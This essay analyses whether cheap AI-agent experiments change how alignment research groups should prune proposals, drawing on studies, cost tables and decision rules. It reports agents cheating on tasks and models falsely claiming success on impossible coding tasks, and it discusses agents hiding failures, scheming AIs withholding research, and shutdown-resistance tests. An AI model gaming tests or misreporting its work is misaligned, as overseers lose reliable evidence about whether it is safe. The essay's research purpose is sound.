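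Running more tests also seems to have diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues used Petri to check methods from the bottom, middle and top of the rankings for two failures. On deception, where a lower rating is safer, the untrained model got 7.5 out of 10, a method near the middle got 5.4 and the top-ranked one got 5.7. On prompt injection, the ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, in the same order. Most of the improvement came from finding a decent method and little from finding the best one, though with four methods per failure, this is only suggestive.

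Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and none of the methods they reported as winners came from those attempts. The agents in April had also cheated, in ways none of the authors predicted. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for agents that are.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This is a more encouraging result on a production-grade model than the one from April. But the agent used Petri's ratings to choose its solutions, so the ratings were no longer an independent check. They also covered only the ten failures.

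### Does it help to start from different ideas?

The two studies appear to disagree about this. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each agent in one team a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Agents in a second team chose their own directions. They soon converged on a few approaches, mainly training the strong model on its own labels, and progressed much more slowly. Anthropic reports that the second team still reached almost three times the human PGR.

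In August, the breadth of a team's ideas had no clear relation to its score. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one answer to another. Chen and colleagues also ran 30 searches that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and both groups did about equally well.

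They then tried mixing human ideas within a team, using jailbreaks as the example. Some teams of five agents received five different human ideas, some shared one and some received none. The teams with five ideas began with a wider range of methods, but after about 20 attempts their methods were no more varied than those of the other teams. The teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead, though not by enough to rule out chance.

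Part of the difference may come from the kind of help the agents received. An agent given a vague direction can look for something that works, while an agent given a finished human method starts from that method. The April result also comes from only one team of each kind, so the difference could be partly luck.

Another plausible explanation is that researchers had already published good methods for the August failures, so agents that all improved the same method lost little by ignoring the alternatives. On the April problem, the best published methods had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so there was more to gain from trying other approaches. If this is right, variety matters most for problems where known methods do badly.

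An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives this view some support. For two failures, power seeking and sycophancy, they let agents train a model only if a judge found the proposed method surprising enough. The scores were at least as good as those from the ordinary search. On Petri, the winning method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary search's winner, but the one for sycophancy was less safe. It therefore seems worth including novel methods in a search, but not favoring them because they are novel.

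The August results show neither that the human ideas were bad nor that they eventually worked. Agents that started from a human idea could abandon it if something else was clearly better, so a good final score might have nothing to do with that idea. To find out whether an idea can be rescued, a group would have to make the agents keep working on it.

### Choosing experiments efficiently

The cost of testing a proposal also depends on how many experiments it takes to reach an answer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The eight research tasks included one kind on defending models against adversarial prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single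 GPU.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks, at least two on each, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They compared how much computing a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 40 GPU-hours and the model used 20, the model's *compute multiplier* was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so on average it needed about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. The 95% range for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. Recent models have mostly become faster at reaching a good result, which is what matters for the cost of a test.

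The models mostly combined or adjusted known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to sort 540 of the submitted solutions by originality, and it found no components that were absent from the published literature. It found none in the human solutions either, so the lack of new components reflects the tasks as much as the models.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. An agent with this habit can drop a workable proposal or keep an unworkable one because of chance variation in a single run, and running more experiments won't help if it misreads each of them.

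The models also did worse without a clear score to aim for. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told two models only that a score existed, not how it was calculated. Both models' multipliers fell to about half their usual values or less, though with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the score.

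An agent could save even more by predicting an experiment's result instead of running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same attempt. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030. This task is easier than choosing between two untried ideas, because the model can see how similar experiments turned out. Leading models in 2025 did no better than guessing at the harder task.

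### The cost of one test

The cost of testing one method can be roughly estimated from the August study. Five agents worked for 48 hours, or 240 agent-hours, which cost $960 in model fees at about $4 an hour. They produced about 160 methods for each failure, so each method took at most an hour and a half of agent time, or $6. Half an hour of GPU time adds a dollar or two, and scoring and monitoring add a little more. Eight hours of a human researcher's time, at $150 an hour, cost $1,200 and produced one untested idea.

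| Work | Cost with agents | Cost with people |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong search, April 2026 | $18,000 | About $16,800 for a much smaller search, on assumed hours and pay |
| Search for a remedy to one alignment failure, August 2026 | Up to $960 in model fees for about 160 tested methods | Up to $1,200 for one untested idea |
| One attempt at a 40-GPU-hour research task, October 2026 | $282 | $9,123 |

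A fair test of an alignment proposal may cost more than $10, because it may need many variations, and most of the 160 methods were variations on a few ideas. If a search really examined five separate proposals, each cost about $190 in model fees. That is well above $6 per method, but still less than a sixth of the price of one untested human idea.

The saving also applies mainly to labour. In the last row of the table, the prices for agents and for people each include up to $100 of GPU time, at $2.50 an hour. Nearly all of the $9,123 for people paid for their time, so using an agent instead greatly reduced the total. The proportional saving would be much smaller for an experiment that needed $100,000 of computing whoever ran it.

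Chen and colleagues' larger experiments were already close to this situation. They ran two searches, each lasting a week, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each search used 12 agents with eight GPUs apiece, or about 16,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $40,000 at $2.50 an hour. The agents' fees would be about $8,000 if each agent still cost $4 an hour. In the searches on small models, fees were the larger part of the cost.

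Choosing experiments better would also reduce computing costs. If Opus 5.5's advantage in TasteVal carried over to large models, a search that costs $40,000 in computing when an expert directs it would cost about $17,500 when the agent does. Nobody has shown that it does, since every TasteVal task ran on a single GPU and gave quick, clear results. Proposals for much more capable systems will probably need the most expensive tests, where the evidence of savings is weakest.

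### Questions that no program can score

Many research questions don't come with a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and extra money for GPUs. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference.

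They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the researchers had started with. But they gave up on those hypotheses after small tests too weak to settle anything. The agent working on changed data considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

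The other agent had planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods. After five hours it had some positive results from the first method and ignored the other two. AI reviewers kept telling both agents that their papers weren't good enough, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

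These agents were deciding which of their own ideas to drop, and they did it badly. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses first and rejected ideas quickly, which left them with the least interesting ones. A group that hands a whole question to an agent may never notice these false negatives, because it sees the finished paper but not the ideas the agent dropped on the first day.

The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were grading work written by an AI. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which may have influenced how they designed the study and interpreted the results. Many of the same problems appeared when one question was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although that agent spent all of its budget in just over two days.

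Newer models may do better, but skill at choosing scored experiments isn't enough for open-ended questions. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, making it nearly as efficient as the best human experts, but it failed on both open-ended questions. A likely reason is that in TasteVal it could see from a score when an approach was failing and how far it still had to go, while on the open-ended questions it had to judge both for itself.

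A group can sometimes solve this by inventing a score, but somebody has to design it. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, groups designing metrics with conceptual research rather than with running experiments, because he expects metric design and experiments to need different kinds of automation. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) looked at agents that create benchmarks and found that people are still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. In the August study, human ideas made no difference, but people had already chosen the benchmarks.

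AI reviewers might eventually make open-ended results cheaper to judge. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, they raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers they reviewed deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good. Until someone shows that AI reviewers can also recognise good work, a group needs an expert who knows the question. At $150 an hour, two days of the expert's time would cost $2,400, about twice the model fees for either agent.

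## Do cheaper experiments remove the need for theoretical pruning?

Cheaper experiments make it worth testing some proposals that critics have rejected. In the running example, the testing threshold is (c + 1)/73, where c is the cost of a test. When a test costs 2, the threshold is 4.1%. If AI agents cut the cost to 0.2, the threshold falls to 1.6%. This tenfold saving is a more cautious assumption than the roughly thirtyfold saving on small, automatically scored experiments, because a group still has to pay for computing.

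The imaginary critic who passes 70% of workable proposals and 30% of unworkable ones rejects 68 proposals out of 100. On average, 2.2% of those 68 are workable, which is now above the threshold for testing. Testing all 68 would have lost 94.5 units at the old price but gains 27.9 at the new one, so the group should test them too. Even a price of 0.6 would have been low enough to justify this.

When tests are cheaper, a critic also has to be more accurate to justify dropping the proposals it rejects. Suppose the critic still passes 30% of unworkable proposals. If a test costs 2, the group is right to drop the rejects as long as the critic passes at least 43% of workable proposals. That minimum rises to 78% if a test costs 0.2, and a group can't assume that its own critics are that accurate.

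Cheaper experiments are a strong reason to prune fewer proposals if the price of a test is all that matters, but that conclusion can easily change once the other downsides of testing are counted.

| Test | Calculation | Testing threshold | Worth testing the rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 2 | 3/73 | 4.1% | No |
| Costs 0.2 | 1.2/73 | 1.6% | Yes |
| Free | 1/73 | 1.4% | Yes |
| Costs 0.2, and each unworkable proposal developed does harm of 20 | 3.2/75 | 4.3% | No |
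| Costs 0.2, plus 1 for a person to read each result | 2.2/73 | 3.0% | No |

### Why a free test still has a threshold

Even if the test were free, it would still pass one in ten unworkable proposals, and the group would then spend 10 developing each of them. If the group tests all 68 rejects, about eight pass, and only about one of those is workable. Developing the unworkable ones that pass costs 66.5, almost five times the 13.6 spent on tests.

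Once a test costs only 0.2, making it more accurate lowers the threshold more than making it cheaper does. If the test passed 5% of unworkable proposals instead of 10%, the threshold would fall from 1.6% to 1.0%. Making the test free would lower the threshold only to 1.4%.

Agents might also reduce the cost of development. If that cost fell tenfold too, from 10 to 1, the threshold would be about 0.4%, and very few proposals would fall below it. But fully developing an alignment method usually means training and checking large models, and most of that cost is computing. Development will probably get cheaper more slowly than small experiments.

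False positives can also do harm once a developer trusts them. If each unworkable proposal the group develops does additional harm of 20, the threshold is 4.3%, slightly higher than when tests cost ten times as much and mistakes did no harm. A free test would lower it only to 4.0%. Any harm above about 4, less than half the cost of development, keeps the rejects below the threshold. A group in this position would gain more from a stricter test than from a cheaper one.

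### Who reads the results?

An agent can run an experiment at very little cost, but somebody may still have to check what it did. If checking takes expert time worth 1, each test costs 1.2 in total, the threshold is 3.0%, and the rejected proposals stay dropped. They are worth testing only if checking costs less than about 0.41, or 23% of the 1.8 that the agents save.

Many scientists seem to spend about that much of the time AI saves them on checking its outputs. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI outputs, and 89% spent more than a tenth. The survey covers many sciences and many uses of AI, so we can't tell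 from it whether an alignment experiment would fall above or below 23%. It does suggest that a group should include checking in the calculation.

The group could save money by having people read only the successful results. The threshold would then be 1.8%, low enough to justify testing the rejects. But nobody would notice when a good idea failed because of a bug or a badly chosen setting, as debate training did before its developers limited the length of the critic's objections. If this lowered the share of workable proposals that pass from 80% to 60%, the threshold would rise to 2.4%, and the rejects would again be just below it.

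### A longer queue

AI systems also make proposals cheaper to produce, so the number waiting for a test may not fall. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise states that agents have made ideas abundant and relatively cheap, while testing them in most sciences remains slow and expensive.

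The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. It also didn't measure how good the untested hypotheses were, and a growing backlog would matter much less if the ideas were bad. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, admitted this second limitation to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, but suspected that many of the hypotheses were worth considering.

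Testing may also be less of a bottleneck in alignment than in biology. Codreanu expects AI to speed up discovery faster in fields where researchers can test hypotheses on a computer, and many alignment experiments can be run that way. He adds that these fields still need computing power, good data and good benchmarks.

Suppose a group used to spend 64 on testing the 32 proposals that its critic passed. At the new price, the same budget pays for 320 tests. If AI systems have also raised the number of proposals from 100 to 1,000 without changing their quality, the critic passes 320 of them, and testing those uses the whole budget. Testing the other 680 would still be worthwhile, with a net gain of 279, but the group would need another 136 for the tests and 785 to develop the proposals that passed them.

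The group then uses the critic's verdict to decide which proposals to test first. Testing a proposal the critic liked gains about 7 units on average, before subtracting the cost of the test, compared with about 0.6 for one the critic rejected. Rejected proposals stay in the queue, and the group tests them if money is left over.

A larger batch could also contain a smaller share of workable proposals. If only 1% of the 1,000 are workable, testing them all at 0.2 each would lose 470 units, while testing only the 304 that the critic passes would gain about 146. Cheaper tests shift the range of priors in which the critic's verdict matters from 1.8–9.1% to about 0.7–3.8%. A group can therefore ignore its critic on more of the promising batches, but the critic becomes useful on batches that were previously too poor to test at all. It may be less accurate on those batches, since reviewers in the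 study by Si and colleagues overrated AI-written ideas until they saw results.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests that research agents should choose what to work on by its plausibility, its cost and how much a result would reduce uncertainty. The value of success should also count, because an unlikely idea with a large enough benefit can be worth testing first. Agents may discourage researchers from pursuing such ideas. Gamble reports that about half of the scientists surveyed said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

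AI systems might also help researchers decide which ideas to test first. In an example from Google DeepMind, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs to treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two candidates, and the company's research agent, Co-Scientist, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to show whether Peltz or the agent chooses better, and the company chose the example. Still, if Peltz had tested only his own choices, he would have missed both drugs that worked.

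### Can variety replace research taste?

If tests are cheap enough, a group might need less "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, because it could try a wide variety of ideas and keep whatever works. Anthropic's April 2026 study of weak-to-strong supervision gives this view some support. Agents given different starting directions progressed much faster than agents that chose their own, and many directions worked even though the researchers had expected them to fail.

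This is an argument against the critic's accuracy. If the critic is no better than a coin toss, 5% of the rejects are workable, the same share as in the whole batch. That is above every threshold in the table, including the one for a test that costs 2, so the group should have ignored such a critic even before agents made tests cheaper. Cheap experiments would still help, because the group could test enough rejects to see how many work and so discover that the critic is unreliable.

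Variety can replace taste only if something else identifies the ideas that worked, as a scoring program did in the April study. In the August study, variety made no clear difference even with such a program. Without a reliable score, a group would have varied results but no way to choose among them.

### Which kind of judgement becomes more valuable?

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He argues that good judgement becomes more valuable as experiments get cheaper, and that funders should stop paying for people who mainly carry out other people's plans.

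Africa expected AI to automate nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. He was much less optimistic about "formalization", which means turning a vague worry into a precise question. Examples include defining deceptive alignment clearly enough to write a test for it, and designing an experiment that would reveal something important about a threat. An AI system can suggest 20 definitions, but he thought a person would still have to judge which one captured the original worry. He expected AI to make formalization perhaps twice as productive, with no dramatic change within 18 months.

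In the running example, he is right about the people who design tests. Suppose they improved the test until it made no mistakes. When a test costs 2, the group tests only the 32 proposals that the critic passed, and a perfect test would raise the total gain from 159.5 to 251. When a test costs 0.2, the group tests all 100 proposals, and a perfect test would raise the gain from 245 to 430. The improvement is worth about twice as much at the lower cost because more proposals are tested.

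The calculation gives less support for judging individual proposals. At the old price, the critic's free opinion was worth 94.5 units. At the new price, the group does best by testing every proposal, so the opinion is worth nothing unless the queue outgrows the budget or the proposals get worse. Africa's argument is therefore mainly about the test's pass rates, a and b. A group that accepts it should move its best theorists from vetoing proposals to designing experiments.

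His evidence for a shortage of formalization is limited. Researchers working on three of the five agendas he discusses say they haven't found the right precise questions, and he calls the quantitative evidence "thin". He also concedes that taste might be ordinary reasoning and search, in which case AI systems could acquire it suddenly. So far, his distinction has held up fairly well. By October 2026, the best models chose experiments more efficiently than human experts when a program scored the results, but agents had done badly on the two open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave them.

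### Errors that agents share

Cheap tests may reduce the problem of false positives, because a group can afford to run them twice. Suppose it retests every proposal that passes and develops only those that pass again. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, 64% of workable proposals and 1% of unworkable ones pass both. Even if developing an unworkable proposal does harm of 20, the threshold falls from 4.3% to 0.9%, so the rejects become worth testing.

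But both tests may miss the same flaws. If 5% of unworkable proposals pass both, the threshold is 2.9%, and the rejected proposals stay dropped. Whether repeated cheap experiments can replace criticism therefore depends heavily on whether their errors are independent.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute expect agents' errors to be more correlated than people's. Copies of the same model share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that produces ten papers, each suggesting that the next model isn't scheming. The papers look like strong evidence, but they all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

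They also expect these errors to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as putting a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And agents produce so much work that reviewers may feel pressure to hurry.

An agent could also hide a proposal's failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. An agent that has to make an unworkable alignment proposal succeed is in a similar position. Newer models may behave better, and a monitor may catch many of these attempts. But in the running example, the rejects would no longer be worth testing at 0.2 each if undetected mistakes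 raised the pass rate of unworkable proposals from 10% to just over 14%, even if false positives did no harm.

So the dispute is over a, the share of unworkable proposals that pass, and the argument assumes that H, the harm from a false positive, could be very large. That assumption fits the decision Bowkis and colleagues consider, whether to deploy a new model. Other sciences recover from many errors because later experiments expose them, but an AI developer might deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error. A false positive does less harm when a group is only deciding which proposals to study further, provided the group tests those proposals more strictly before anyone relies on them. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how closely agents' errors are related, so the size of the problem remains unknown.

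Their argument doesn't support theoretical critics either. They include choosing research directions among the tasks "for which human judgement is systematically flawed", and point out that whole scientific fields have refused to accept well-supported ideas or spent years on unproductive ones. If they are right, a group should distrust a confident rejection about as much as a surprising success from an agent. The group could use different models for its two tests, have a person design one of them, or choose a second test that relies on different assumptions.

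### Will agents learn to judge the harder proposals?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith expects automating empirical alignment research to help later with conceptual research. People can evaluate empirical research fairly well, but they can do little to check conceptual research except think about it. Automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on better ways to evaluate AI outputs, such as using AI assistants to help human reviewers, studying how models behave on new kinds of task, and looking inside models for signs of deception. People could then use these methods to check conceptual work they can't check now.

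Agents have already made many empirical proposals easier to test. If Carlsmith is right, they will later make conceptual proposals easier to check, and perhaps make those checks more accurate. A conceptual proposal that isn't worth testing today might be worth testing in a year or two, so a group should shelve it instead of rejecting it. The group could reasonably return to it once reviewers with AI assistance can match experts on questions whose answers are already known.

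Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the second stage will follow so easily from the first. Developers could train an agent on research tasks they can check and hope it also does well on tasks they can't, but they couldn't confirm this without some other way to evaluate the harder tasks. Breaking a hard question into easier ones might help, though some pieces would still require difficult judgements, and nobody has a good method for combining uncertain answers that depend on one another.

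Carlsmith admits it is an open question how far AI assistance can take a reviewer. He finds it hard to imagine it helping average online workers evaluate new research in string theory, for example. He also warns that the help could come too late, or that a scheming AI could deliberately withhold good research. Researchers can test part of this disagreement now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts tasks that an expert can easily check, or giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. If assisted reviewers did well on both, that would strengthen the case for shelving conceptual proposals until such help is available.

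### What theory still does

The case for testing rejected proposals is strongest when a program can score the result directly. Suppose a method is meant to stop current models from giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. An agent can train a model, run several benchmarks and report whether the behaviour improved, and few people need to read the details unless the method does well. When a test takes so little work, an argument that the method probably won't work is a poor reason to skip it, though a proof that it can't work is still a good one.

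Theory is still useful for checking the score. A critic can ask how a method might raise the score without fixing the behaviour, and propose a second benchmark on which that shortcut would fail. In the August study, when agents had only one benchmark for a problem, their best methods often failed on others. Designing such checks is a better use of the critic's time than predicting which of 160 methods will score highest, because the agents can test each method for a few dollars.

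Many proposals can be tested only on a stand-in for the real problem. Anthropic says the weak model in its weak-to-strong task stands in for people, and the strong model for an AI much smarter than they are. A program can score the strong model precisely, but it can't determine how closely the weak model resembles a human supervisor. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research in general "enormously challenging", although benchmarks and auditing tools can quantify common failures such as deception and sycophancy.

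Agents make these proposals less expensive to test, but they don't make the tests more valid. A group could run the same experiment a hundred times and still not know whether the result would hold for the systems it cares about. Someone has to explain why it should hold and then look for a situation where that explanation would fail.

Debate shows how theory can guide this work. According to an analysis of prover-estimator debate, the method depends on how easily a single wrong step can overturn an argument. Researchers could test this by hiding errors both in arguments that survive a few mistakes and in arguments that don't, then checking whether debate finds them. A programme of testing debate on ordinary reading questions might never include this experiment. If debate failed only on the fragile arguments, the researchers would know which uses to drop. If it failed on both kinds, they would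 have a much better reason to drop the whole proposal than the original objection gave them.

Other proposals have no safe test yet. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can responsibly place a very capable AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models less capable than people, and those methods may stop working on more capable ones. Cheaper agents don't change this, because the experiment would still be dangerous and the system it requires doesn't exist yet.

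Argument is then the only filter, and the group should use it carefully. It can reject a precise proposal that critics have proved unworkable, such as utility indifference. For a vaguer proposal, it can ask a theorist to work out the implications for existing models. For instance, the claim that a training method would prevent a powerful AI from resisting shutdown might imply that a weaker model trained the same way won't try to disable a simulated shutdown button, even when doing so would help it finish its task. If the model tried to disable the button, that would count against the proposal, but leaving the button alone would be weaker evidence in its favor, since the model might be too weak to find a plan for disabling it.

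This work can make a proposal testable after a group has shelved it. Africa thinks new ways of checking claims, such as tools that quickly turn a formal definition into predictions, would boost conceptual alignment research more than any other single change. If such tools arrive, a group will need to know which proposals it rejected because of a proof and which it rejected only because it had no way to test them.

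## How should a portfolio be cut when both errors are possible?

A group that has to cut 100 proposals to a manageable number will make both kinds of mistake, because its critics and its experiments are both fallible. It can still influence which mistake it makes more often, largely by choosing how many critics must approve a proposal and how soon to stop funding one that starts weakly.

### How many critics should have to agree?

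*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of combining fallible judges. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if both judges accept it. In a *polyarchy*, one acceptance is enough, as when an inventor turned down by one firm takes the idea to another.

Suppose two critics each pass 70% of workable proposals and 30% of unworkable ones, and make their mistakes independently. If both must approve, 49% of workable proposals (0.7²) and 9% of unworkable ones (0.3²) get through. If one approval is enough, the group drops only what both reject, so 91% of workable proposals and 51% of unworkable ones get through.

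The table applies these rules to the running example of 100 proposals, five of them workable. The last three columns show the group's average total gain if it tests every proposal that passes and the critics work for free.

| Rule | Workable passed | Unworkable passed | Test costs 2 | Test costs 2, false positives do harm of 20 | Test costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 70% | 30% | 160 | 103 | 217 |
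| Both of two | 49% | 9% | 146 | 129 | 166 |
| Either of two | 91% | 51% | 173 | 76 | 269 |
| At least two of three | 78% | 22% | 213 | 172 | 257 |

The two-critic rules differ only in how they treat proposals on which the critics disagree. There are 42 of these, of which 2.1 are workable on average. That is 5%, the same as before anyone read them, because the two opinions cancel out. When a test costs 2, the testing threshold is 4.1%, so the group should test these proposals and let either critic approve. If each unworkable proposal that the group develops also does harm of 20, the threshold rises to 6.7% and the group should require both approvals. Sah and Stiglitz reach the same principle for projects in general, that one acceptance should be enough if projects with mixed reviews are profitable on average.

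A third opinion is often better than either rule. If a third critic reads only the 42 disputed proposals and breaks the ties, the gain at a test cost of 2 rises from 173 to 213, so each extra reading is worth up to about 0.9. Sah and Stiglitz later extended their analysis in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), which works out how much agreement a committee should require.

Two critics can also be useful when one is not. At a test cost of 0.2, a group with one critic does best to ignore the critic's verdicts and test everything, for a gain of 245. With two critics, the group can drop the proposals that both reject, only 1% of which are workable, and gain 269.

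This advantage depends on the critics making different mistakes. If the second critic copies the first critic's verdict half the time, 1.7% of the proposals that both reject are workable. That is just above the threshold of 1.6%, so the group should go back to testing everything. If the critics always agree, the second adds nothing under any rule.

Changing the rule can also change how strictly people judge. Sah and Stiglitz point out that in a polyarchy nobody rechecks a firm's acceptances, and some of the projects it sees have already been rejected by other firms, so a sensible firm sets a higher standard than it would in a hierarchy. When standards were fixed, they found that a worse batch of projects made polyarchy less attractive relative to hierarchy. But in an example where the judges adjusted their standards, polyarchy did better than hierarchy whenever good projects were in the minority.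 A group that starts letting either critic approve a proposal should therefore measure the pass rates again rather than assume they will stay at 70% and 30%.

### Starting small and doubling the budget

After critics decide which proposals to test, the group must decide how much to test each one before comparing it with the others. *Successive halving* starts every proposal on a small budget, drops the worse half, doubles the budget for the rest and repeats until one is left.

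Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, used this method to choose settings for training machine learning models. A model can be scored before its training finishes, so they could stop poor runs early. They typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than standard methods did.

With 16 proposals and a total budget of 64 units, which might be weeks of agent time, the procedure runs as follows.

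| Round | Proposals left | New units for each | Total units for each | Cost of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 | 16 |

The last two proposals get 15 units each. Giving all 16 that much would take 240 units, and dividing the 64 equally would give each proposal only 4.

The procedure works badly for proposals that start slowly. Suppose 15 of the proposals settle immediately at scores of 30, 32, 34 and so on up to 58. The sixteenth needs a lot of adjustment, and scores 20 after one unit of work, 45 after three, 70 after seven and 90 after fifteen. It is the best proposal, but the group drops it because it comes last in the first round, after one unit of work. With a total budget of 192, each proposal would get three units in the first round. The sixteenth proposal would then come eighth, just survive the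 cut, and go on to win.

Debate training did badly in its early runs and could have been dropped in this way. Jamieson and Talwalkar show that two candidates are ranked correctly once each one's interim score differs from its final score by less than half the gap between their final scores. But nobody knows in advance how long that takes. A candidate may improve arbitrarily slowly, so no finite test can prove that it isn't the best. Jamieson and Talwalkar can guarantee that halving finds the best candidate only if the budget is large enough. When the required budget is unknown, they suggest doubling the whole budget and running the procedure again.

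Repeated rounds have the same drawback as a hierarchy. If a workable proposal has an independent 90% chance of surviving each of four rounds, it has only a 66% chance of surviving all of them.

Halving also produces a winner even if none of the candidates is any good. If each of the 16 proposals has an independent 5% chance of being workable, there is a 44% chance that none of them is. The group therefore needs a minimum standard as well as a ranking. It may also want to keep more than one finalist, since keeping only the top proposal would discard a workable one that ranked second.

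A group can protect proposals that start slowly by asking their supporters beforehand how much progress they expect after one unit of work and after three. It can then compare each proposal's progress with that forecast as well as with its rivals' progress. The forecast has to be specific, because otherwise supporters of any failed proposal could say it was only starting slowly.

### Managing families of ideas

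Ranking proposals one by one can fill a shortlist with variations on the same idea. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google Cloud AI Research designed to avoid this in research run by AI agents. The system, called Agentic Idea Manager, repeats the following steps until the budget runs out.

1. It sorts all the ideas so far into groups that share a broad approach.
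2. It ranks the groups, and the untested ideas within each group, using the results so far and how little is known about each.
3. It decides how many ideas to test at once. More tests in parallel cover more ideas, while fewer let each result influence the next choice.
4. For each test, it decides whether to *exploit* a highly ranked group or *explore* a neglected one, and then makes the same choice among the ideas in that group.
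5. Separate agents turn the chosen ideas into code and run it.
6. An auditor checks whether the code really tested the idea and whether it cheated.
7. The system proposes more ideas by refining successes, combining ideas, repairing failures or trying something new.

The auditor keeps a faulty implementation from counting against an idea. If the code tested something other than the idea described, AIM rewrites the description to match what the agent ran and records the score under the new description. It discards results obtained by cheating.

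Choi and colleagues tested AIM on ten engineering tasks, such as speeding up a sorting program or choosing training data. On the five tasks that involved making software faster, AIM averaged 67.0%, compared with 65.4% for the best rival, ScientistOne. On the other five tasks, which were longer, AIM averaged 55.8% and ScientistOne 50.9%.

These are modest gains from only three runs per task. About two-thirds of the lead on the longer tasks came from data selection, where AIM scored 61.8 and ScientistOne 45.1. A simpler system that kept refining one program scored 82.7 on that task. Choi and colleagues suspect that careful tuning helped more than new approaches in data selection.

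They also removed parts of AIM one at a time on a single task, where the full system scored 90.5%. The score fell to 85.9% without the grouping and ranking, and to 87.6% without the auditor. Removing the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting lowered it least, to 89.2%. In one example from the data selection task, the system tested two ideas from the same group of six. The top-ranked idea scored 0.119, while the fifth-ranked idea scored 0.377 and equalled the best result so far.

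#### When breadth matters

Choi and colleagues also analyse when it helps to try many different directions. Suppose there are K plausible directions, G of them good, and a group tries C of them. If every direction looks equally promising beforehand, the chance of trying at least one good direction is

P = 1 − (K−G choose C) / (K choose C)

where "K choose C" is the number of ways to pick C items from K. If 50 of 100 directions are good, trying four gives a better than 90% chance of including a good one. If only five are good, the group has to try 37.

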